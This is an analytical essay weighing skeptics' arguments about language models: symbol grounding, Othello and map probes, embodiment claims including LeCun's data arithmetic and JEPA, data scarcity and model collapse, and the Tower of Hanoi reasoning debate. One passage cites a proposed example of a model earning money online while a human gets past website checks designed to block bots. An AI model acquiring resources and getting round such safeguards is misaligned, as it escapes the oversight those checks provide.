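Some replies reject Bender and Koller's definition. On one view, a word's meaning is its role in a system of concepts. "Checkmate" is tied to "king", "attack" and "legal move", and someone who has mastered those ties arguably knows what it means even if they have never touched a chess piece. The view is plausible for "checkmate" and "three" but less so for "red". Rapaport counts such ties as syntax, because they all hold inside the system, and reserves "semantics" for relations with the outside world.

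*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a phrase's reference and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense because they present it in different ways. This part of the dispute is about how to define meaning. If meaning is only reference, the octopus has none, but if sense counts too, a model's internal representations can arguably carry some.

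A model's words might also refer to things because people's words do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. In 2024 the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words may refer in a similar way, through the history of human use behind its training text. But Putnam intended to use the word as other people do, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. This reply also would not satisfy Harnad, who wants the system itself to connect its words to things.

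### Looking for a world inside the network

Researchers have also searched networks for internal models of what their training data describes. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the type used in language models, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs and flipping their opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that the network saw only lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3", with no information about the rules or the board. At its best it chose legal moves 99.99% of the time. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing. It still made almost no illegal moves in games from the missing quarter.

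They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when reading an untrained network. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers changed the activity to match a board with one disc altered and checked which moves the network then predicted. Judged by the altered board, the predictions contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with 2.7 when the researchers left the activity alone. The network evidently used its internal board to predict moves.

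Wallis (2026) suggests instead, in *LLMs and the ZPD*, that language models that play chess do not track pieces but complete the performance of a game, with each token standing for a move and not for an object. This may be true of some models, but it fits the Othello network poorly, since changing the network's internal representation of a single disc changed its moves to match.

Othello is a small, closed world, but full-sized language models provide similar evidence. Also in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave models from Meta's Llama 2 family the names of almost 40,000 places and fitted a linear probe to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. With the largest model, the estimates accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of the fitting. The models learned these locations from text, some of which lists coordinates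 and distances, and the probe's success does not show how much the models rely on this information.

Such models can also be less coherent than their outputs suggest. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. It produced valid routes almost every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs contained impossible streets. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%.

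These experiments weaken the claim that a network trained on sequences can learn only sequences. They do not show whether the Othello network's internal board is about Othello. Li and colleagues used their knowledge of the game to interpret the network's activity, and the same pattern could stand for anything else with the same structure. Harnad's question is what would make it stand for one thing rather than another without their interpretation.

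### Images, tools and feedback

The most capable models no longer learn from text alone. Captioned photographs pair words with something outside language. An agent that runs a program and reads the output pairs code with its effect, a connection Bender and Koller thought a model trained only on Java code would lack. Human feedback comes closer to communicative intent, because people compare answers and judge which one better fulfills the request.

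Bender and Koller accept that such additions matter, and write that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text plus grounding data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. They count the tests that programmers include in their code as partial grounding, if the learner can recognize them. Their main claim, which is about text alone, therefore does not apply to today's leading models, whether or not it is true.

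Linking words to images may not require much extra data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that representations learned from text and from images line up closely after a simple linear transformation, and presents this as evidence against the octopus argument. However, researchers normally need some matched word-image pairs to find the transformation, and those pairs are a small amount of grounding. This would fit Harnad's finding that about 1% of a dictionary can define the rest.

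A skeptic can still say that pictures and program outputs are the wrong kind of connection, and some think that only a body could supply the right kind. Bender and Koller instead cite evidence from children that suggests social interaction is needed. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and toddlers learn a word more readily when the speaker is attending to the same object. But networks do learn to name objects from captioned photographs, even though television, which also combines language with pictures, did not teach the children German. Evidence about children is therefore an unreliable guide to what networks need.

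Searle's argument still applies with these additions. He considered a robot with a camera and replied that the person in the room would receive its signals as more symbols to match by rule. Similarly, a network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. If following rules for symbols can never amount to understanding, adding new kinds of symbols will not help. But a brain also receives the world only as nerve impulses, so Searle needs biology to make the difference, and the thought experiment does not show that it does.

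### Sorting the premises by version

| Version | Premise | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | A program responds only to the form of its symbols. | Definition | Widely accepted |
| Searle | Following such a program can never amount to understanding. | Conceptual claim | Disputed, and no behavior could settle it |
| Harnad | Definitions made only of other words lead in circles. | Observation | True of dictionaries |
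| Harnad | Some symbols need a direct connection to what the system senses. | Linking premise | Disputed as a condition for understanding; weak as a guide to performance |
| Bender and Koller | Meaning relates form to something outside language. | Definition | One of several in use |
| Bender and Koller | A learner cannot infer that relation from text alone. | Linking premise | Proved in part for speakers' intentions; unproved as a whole |
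| Bender and Koller | A system trained only on text will fail a sensitive enough test. | Prediction | Wrong about simple sums; otherwise too vague to score |

Only Searle's version makes no prediction about behavior. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. They judged GPT-4.5, when it was instructed to play a human character, to be the human 73% of the time. Bender and Koller could object that five minutes is too short for a sensitive test. The result doesn't count against Searle's argument, which already assumes a machine that can pass for human. But a skeptic who relies on Searle can't cite a chatbot's mistakes as support either.

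## The argument that intelligence needs a body

Some skeptics think that only a body could ground a machine's words, but people who say that intelligence needs a body can mean at least three different things. Some define "intelligent" so that nothing without a body counts. Others claim that no system can become intelligent without sensing and acting in the physical world. Still others mean that physical skill is the hardest part of intelligence, so machines will acquire it last. Evidence can count against the second and third claims, but not against the first, because it is a definition.

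The claim about the word "intelligence" comes mainly from enactivist philosophers, who hold that thinking is part of how a living thing keeps itself alive. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists whose work inspired the movement, described living as a process of cognition. A bacterium that swims toward sugar has something at stake, and on this view that gives it a kind of understanding that a chess program lacks. If "intelligent" means this, a machine that settled every open question in mathematics would still not be intelligent unless it also had to keep itself alive. An enactivist could then agree with an AI optimist about everything the machine does and still deny that it is intelligent.

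### Dreyfus, Brooks and the causal claim

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI in the 1960s, when programs worked by applying explicit rules to stored facts. He argued that people do not think this way. Someone who walks into a kitchen to make tea notices the kettle and ignores the wallpaper, without first listing the objects in the room and working out which ones matter. Their habits, needs and body already direct their attention. A program that has only facts needs rules to pick out the relevant ones, and then more rules for applying those rules, with no obvious end.

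This argument assumes that a machine must work by explicit rules. Dreyfus recognized that neural networks do not. In the 1990s he argued that there are many ways to generalize from a set of examples, and that a network would need something like human needs and a human body to generalize as people do. Language models are evidence against this view, at least for language, because they generalize from text well enough to hold long conversations. Dreyfus's defenders can reply that people with bodies wrote the text and had already sorted out what was relevant.

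Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to the causal claim through engineering. In the 1980s he built robots without a central model of their surroundings. One simple layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third could override the wandering to send it toward a distant spot. He pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first vertebrates, and only about half a billion more to produce people, who invented writing some 5,000 years ago. He inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. But the time evolution took is a weak measure of how hard reasoning is for engineers, since evolution was not a process directed at producing reasoning.

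In a 1948 report, Alan Turing wrote that the surest way to make a machine think was probably to build one with cameras and wheels and let it roam the countryside. He thought this was too slow and impractical, and proposed to start with a machine that had almost no body and try it on games, mathematics and codes. *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea that intelligence needs a body to this report, but it omits that proposal when it credits Turing with the view that machine intelligence must develop through physical engagement with the world.

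The same survey describes two later versions of the causal claim. In 1999 Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued that the body itself performs some functions people attribute to the brain. For example, mechanical legs with the right proportions can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer. In 2005 the psychologist Linda Smith proposed that human thinking develops through interaction with the environment, as when infants learn how objects behave by touching and moving them.

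A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports the importance of action. They put pairs of kittens in a small carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. The walkers later judged depth normally, but the passengers did not until they had spent a couple of days moving about freely. However, the skill the passengers lacked, guiding movement by sight, is itself a bodily skill. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy may never crawl or walk, yet their intelligence usually develops normally. This suggests that intelligence can develop without much movement, but it doesn't show that intelligence can develop without a body, because these children can still see, hear and touch.

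### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun puts numbers on a version of the causal claim. In the interview that IT之家 covered in November 2026, he said that a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At about three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

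16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

By age four, a child has taken in at least as much data through sight alone as the largest language models get from text. LeCun cites this to support his view that text alone will never be enough.

LeCun's figure for the optic nerves is reasonable. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that one human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. But the child's total is only 1.3 to 1.9 times the model's, so if only the number of bytes mattered, doubling the text would put the model ahead. LeCun's conclusion therefore also depends on his view that text contains the wrong kind of information. He thinks text records only a narrow, abstract slice of what people know, and leaves a model without sound intuitions about physics, causes and space.

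A byte of vision and a byte of text are probably not equally useful for learning. The sentence "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is about 35 bytes. The optic nerves carry that much data in under 20 millionths of a second, but a person can't learn the boiling point of water from a glimpse that short.

Vision is also very repetitive. A toddler's two eyes see nearly the same scene, and it changes little from one moment to the next. Uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 187 megabytes a second, but a streaming service can send a good copy at about 0.6 megabytes a second, roughly 300 times less. The retina has already removed some of the repetition, so the signal in the optic nerves would shrink by less. A good language model can also compress text to about a tenth of its size, which would leave 6 to 9 terabytes. The child's lead would then disappear if the visual signal could be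 compressed by a factor of about 20. A defender of LeCun can reply that repetition is useful, because a system that learns by prediction can learn only from what is predictable. That is a fair point, but it makes a raw byte count an even poorer measure of knowledge.

People born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet they grow up to talk and reason about the physical world as well as anyone. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. These cases show that a person can acquire human intelligence without the visual data that LeCun measured. They do not show that text would be enough, because blind children still handle objects, move around and listen.

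Developers can also train models on video. By 2020, people were uploading about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which matched a four-year-old's total waking hours about every half hour. LeCun objects only to training on text alone, and his arithmetic doesn't show that intelligence needs a body, since a camera can collect the same bytes as an eye.

### The case for world models

LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel must guess details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA turns what it has seen and what comes next into two short lists of numbers, and learns to predict the second list from the first. It can then ignore the leaves and keep track of, for example, a car. If it also learns how actions change the list, it can plan by choosing the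 action whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun's start-up, AMI, raised a reported $1 billion to build such systems, according to Dina.

An early result came from Meta in June 2025, when LeCun still worked there. Its model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as much as a four-year-old has seen, and then from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In laboratories it had never seen, the model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. Nearly all of its training took place without a body, which is some evidence against the causal claim. A toddler can do more after seeing far less, so a lack of video probably wasn't what limited the model. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that human babies also learn language much more efficiently than language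 models do.

### A small model and a much larger one

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which looked like direct evidence for LeCun's view. They compared a text model with 109 million weights to language models with up to 72 billion, measuring how closely each model's arrangement of captions matches a vision model's arrangement of the pictures those captions describe.

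The test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. The vision model, DINOv2, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the text model does the same for each caption. For each picture, the researchers use these lists to find the ten most similar pictures and the ten captions most similar to its own, then count how many of those captions belong to those pictures. The score is the average fraction of the ten that match, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

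| Text model | Weights | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Small model trained to predict the next token of the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |

The small JEPA learned from texts describing 940 million web images, three per image. It was trained to place texts about the same image close together and keep the rest spread out. Next-token prediction instead links a passage to its own continuation, which shares the author's wording and style as well as the subject. The most informative comparison is between the two small models, because both learned from the same texts. The JEPA reached about the same score with 21.6 million training samples as next-token prediction did with 900 million.

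On average, the small model shared 1.8 of ten neighbors with DINOv2, and Qwen shared 1.5. The researchers did not test whether either model could predict what happens when a glass falls off a table, and the small model cannot answer questions. The French site Numerama went well beyond these measurements when it described a small, well-fed model forming a better picture of the world than one 660 times larger (Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*).

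The advantage over the large models also depends on where the descriptions came from. A captioning program generated two of the three texts for each image from the image itself. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced these two with a paraphrase of the text from the web page, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Their four full-size training runs averaged 0.168, but one of them, with a different setting, scored only 0.121.

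None of this is evidence that intelligence needs a body. The small JEPA was trained without images or robots, and it beat its rivals because of how it learned from text. If anything, the result weakens LeCun's premise that text is too poor a source. The paper also proves that, under ideal conditions, a text model and an image model trained separately will learn the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. Those conditions are strict. For example, each caption would have to determine the whole scene, and real captions leave most of it out. The proof also does not cover models that predict the effects of actions, which LeCun needs for planning.

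### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue against both the claim about the word and the causal claim. They define an intelligent agent as one that has motivation, can predict, understands causes, and learns from experience. They say that prediction needs only data, but that the other properties need grounding, which means that something outside the symbols gives the symbols consistent values. An agent must get feedback to know which states are good, and must act and observe the results to learn what causes what. A digital environment with stable rules can provide all this, so they conclude that the agent does not need a body.

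One proposed example is a language model that tries to earn a certain amount of money online. It looks for work, writes and sells small programs, compares the returns and puts more effort into whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers the money, verifies the model's identity to websites and gets past checks designed to block bots. All the ideas must come from the model, but the human still carries out these actions for it, so a stricter example would leave the human out.

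The conclusion depends on how Ma and Narayanan define intelligence, embodiment and grounding. They set aside emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as human properties that intelligence does not require. An enactivist would say that this leaves out what is in dispute. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and do not count a computer's hardware because the same program could run on another machine. For an enactivist, a body is an organism that must keep itself going. Ma and Narayanan also count feedback from a digital environment as grounding, so a chess program that learns by winning and losing is already grounded. Harnad set a much stronger requirement, that a system connect the word "zebra" to zebras.

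The argument that grounding is necessary for intelligence also has a gap. In their appendix, they argue that an agent with all four properties would meet each of five well-known definitions of intelligence. If so, the properties are sufficient for intelligence, and an agent that has them without a body shows that a body is unnecessary. But to show that grounding is *necessary*, they must also rule out intelligence without the properties that depend on it. They assert that prediction alone meets none of the five definitions, which a booster who thinks that language models solve problems by predicting text would reject. The claim about embodiment in their title is therefore better supported than the claim about grounding.

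They concede that, in practice, AI will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also grant that a body may be the only tractable way to learn physical intuition in full, although programs have learned some physical concepts, such as gravity, purely from watching. Brooks could accept most of this. He wanted to know how to build intelligent machines, and a route that exists in principle but takes far too much computation would not have helped him.

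### What systems without bodies have achieved

Programs without bodies play chess and Go better than any person, predict the structures of proteins and discover new algorithms. More recently, Astra solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and another OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof. These results don't affect the claim about the word "intelligence".

They do refute a strong form of the causal claim, which holds that a system can reason abstractly only after learning to perceive and move. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has defended a milder form. IT之家 reports that he thinks AI needs to run embodied simulations in virtual environments to gain physical intuition before it derives formulas or writes code. The Navier–Stokes proof is a difficult case for his view because it concerns the flow of fluids, though a proof about equations may not require much physical intuition.

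A more defensible version of the argument is that a system's knowledge must come from someone with a body, even if the system has none. Harnad similarly suggested that language models draw on the grounding of the people who wrote their text. The best evidence against this is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go better than any person using only the rules and games against itself. But the rules of Go fit on a page and describe everything that can happen on the board, and nobody can write such complete rules for a kitchen. The claim may therefore be true of open-ended knowledge about the world, but it places no limit on what future models can learn, because text written by people with bodies already exists.

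### Moravec's paradox, driverless cars and robots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers play chess or do mathematics at an adult level, but very hard to make them perceive and move as well as a small child. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution, which has refined perception and movement for so long that they feel effortless. Moravec was not a skeptic, and expected robots to catch up as computers became faster.

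The paradox is only a rough pattern. It highlights tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and leaves out the many that are easy or hard for both. Recognizing objects in photographs seemed a perfect example until neural networks became good at it after 2012.

Driving is the physical skill with the best public figures. Alphabet's Waymo sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. By September 2026 it operated in 13 American metropolitan areas, and Bloomberg estimated its fleet at more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, though nearly half of its miles there were driven without a passenger (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By late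 October its cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously (Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

Waymo's cars still work only within set areas. An October expansion reached parts of Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The business is also expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). LeCun's claim that nobody has built a fully self-driving car is true if "fully" means anywhere that a person could drive, but false if it means without a driver.

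Robots with hands are less advanced. Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, but most of these repeat set movements in places designed for them. A home is full of unfamiliar objects, and V-JEPA 2's success rate at moving such objects is too low for household use. Jiang and colleagues identify data as the main bottleneck for robots that learn to turn camera images directly into movements. The internet has plenty of text and video but few records of the forces and motor commands involved in picking something up, so companies pay people to operate robots by remote control and record what they do.

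Learning without a body has helped robots handle unfamiliar situations. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested RT-2, a model trained on web text and images as well as robot demonstrations. It succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model trained mainly on robot data. Brooks expected abstract knowledge to come after physical skill and depend on it, but RT-2 acquired knowledge from the web first, and that knowledge made the robot more capable.

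Moravec has been right about the general order so far, since AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove but cannot reliably clear a table in a stranger's house. The stronger claim, that physical skill will come last, already looks doubtful. Waymo's cars carry tens of thousands of paying passengers a day, while according to Forrester, no model yet has the mental skill of learning a colleague's preferences over several months.

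## The argument that training data will run out or fall short

The supply of human-written text is limited, and some skeptics argue that companies will soon have used it all and that progress will then stall. Others argue that more text would not help much because models only interpolate, meaning that they handle cases close to their training examples and fail on the rest. The claim about quantity is a forecast, so events can prove it wrong. The claim about interpolation is harder to test because it depends on what counts as "close".

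### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the average penalty per token on new text, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the penalty that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

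Doubling the data lowers the last term only from 0.163 to 0.134, and halving the term takes about 12 times as much data. A later re-analysis put β at about 0.37, which lowers that multiple to between six and seven. With either estimate, each further halving needs several times more text than the one before. The formula predicts only the penalty, and a lower penalty does not guarantee any particular skill.

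The DeepMind team also found that a developer with a fixed computing budget should train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the best number of tokens for a budget of *C* operations is about √(20*C*/6). A developer with a hundred times as much computing should therefore use ten times as much data.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from the research group Epoch, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100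 trillion.

They then made two adjustments. Much web text is poor, so they judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text without hurting performance. They also thought that training on good text more than once could be worth up to five times as much data. The adjustments roughly cancel out and leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full projection, which also allows for limits on computing, has a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more data than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, to make them cheaper to run.

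The first version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. By 2024, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could replace books and other curated sources, and that training on the same text repeatedly worked better than expected, so Epoch changed its method. The latest estimates still differ on how much text is left. LeCun's figure of 20 to 30 trillion tokens for nearly all public text seems to contradict Epoch's, but it is reasonable for good text counted once. Common Crawl, the open archive behind many training sets, holds about 130 trillion tokens, and keeping 10% to 40% of that leaves 13 to 52 trillion.

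The published sizes of training sets followed Epoch's trend for at least a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, 2.4 times as many, though other models generated some of Qwen3's training text. If LeCun's figure is typical of 2026, growth has since slowed, but the leading companies rarely publish these numbers.

Other sources would help only a little. Epoch estimated that using private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously compromise privacy. Ten million people typing full-time could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Making better use of existing text is more promising. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that models trained the standard way start to memorize a small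 dataset after too many repetitions, but stronger regularization, which discourages large weights, prevents this. Training several models and combining their predictions helped further.

Villalobos and colleagues did not predict that AI would stall. They expected developers to find substitutes for human text before it ran out.

### "Peak data" and what followed

The debate intensified in late 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen said in November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws are observations, not laws of physics. In December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. Two months later Marcus, who had said in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", collected several such remarks in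 *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). He concluded that pure scaling had failed and that AGI looked increasingly unlikely in the near term.

Sutskever expected only the first stage of training, on human text, to stop driving progress. He suggested agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors, and developers were already using all three.

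In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on text and rewarded it only for correct answers and proper formatting, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the model answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, the score was 86.7%. Neither gain required more human text, although the original model depended on it.

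The claims of late 2024 are hard to judge because they had no dates. If they meant that models would barely improve over the next two years, they were wrong, as Astra's results in September 2026 show. The claim that more human text and computing power would not be enough on their own has held up better, since developers turned to other methods. But no company has tested it by scaling up only those two things.

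### When synthetic data makes models worse

Synthetic data is text written by a model and used to train models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. If this text were as useful for training as human text, it would end the shortage.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated a problem they call model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

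When each model trains on text written by the one before, rare information disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each training set has 1,000 sentences. The chance that the next training set never mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and later models then can't recover it unless they have another source for it.

Collapse occurs only if later generations stop training on the original data. When Shumailov's team kept 10% of the human text in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then compared replacing the human data with synthetic data to adding synthetic data alongside it. In a simple regression problem, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64,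 times its original size. Developers normally keep their old data, so accumulation is closer to what they do.

With a reliable checker, synthetic data can even be better than the usual output of the model that wrote it. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 16 independent attempts will include a correct one about 81% of the time, and a program can discard the wrong ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. It is less clear how to filter essays or business plans, which no program can reliably mark.

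### Even numbers and kiwis

The claim about interpolation would matter even if data were unlimited. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus describes a 1998 experiment that illustrates a very simple form of distribution shift. He trained small neural networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they systematically failed on odd ones.

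Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" both fit the training data perfectly. Nothing in the data indicated which rule Marcus wanted. A person would guess the first, and a network built to treat every position the same way would learn it. The experiment shows that a learner's inductive bias matters, as it did with parity, but not that all neural networks have the wrong one.

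Researchers at Apple ran a more realistic test in October 2024. When they changed the names and numbers in grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell noticeably for many small models but barely changed for the strongest. They then added irrelevant remarks, such as that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to about 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview. Irrelevant details also mislead people, but a drop that large suggests that some models were following the usual pattern of such problems, in which every number is needed.

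### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known evidence on this question comes from a second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with someone else's agent only if their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

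On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for much longer ones. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

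Critics soon found faults in the study. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the researchers had counted River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three as failures, although these have no solution. He also argued that models were running out of space for their answers, since a move takes about ten tokens and a 15-disk solution needs 32,767 moves. When he asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong answer without working it out.

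The revised Apple paper drops the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Its reply on output limits is convincing. By Lawsen's own arithmetic, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and he concedes that most models failed before reaching nine. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255.

But a sudden collapse is weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning. Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so even a model that gets 99% of moves right will seem to hit a wall:

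| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The real decline was steeper than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. If its error rate per move had stayed constant, a 95% success rate at five disks would have fallen only to about 66% at eight. So the models either made more mistakes per move on longer puzzles or stopped attempting them.

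*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' failures on long tasks to trouble carrying out a plan rather than devising one. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked for a running total as more words arrived. Models without a chain of thought made more errors per step as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Reasoning models did not have this weakness. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

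Hanoi is also a poorer test of interpolation than River Crossing, because its algorithm appears in many textbooks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in Hanoi but failed an 11-move crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this may be because crossings that large are rare on the web. The difference could also arise because a simple rule gives every move in Hanoi, while a crossing requires search.

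In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed at around eight disks when they asked for only a few moves at a time, so output limits were not the whole problem. But when they used only solvable river crossings, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Written solutions for 100 pairs must be extremely rare, so a scarcity of examples on the web does not explain this pattern well.

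### Newer models on the same puzzles

Newer models start to fail on harder problems than older models did. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles without letting them run code. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, but average accuracy dropped sharply at higher levels of complexity, and all six models failed nearly every sudoku. Utsho and colleagues hold that real reasoning would decline gradually, so they read a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching. The table above shows why a sudden drop doesn't imply pattern matching.

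Results on Blocks World problems are more favorable to the models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at them, and that the length of its reasoning grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In its notes, the model lists which blocks are in the way and deals with them in order. This is what one would expect from a model that follows a procedure.

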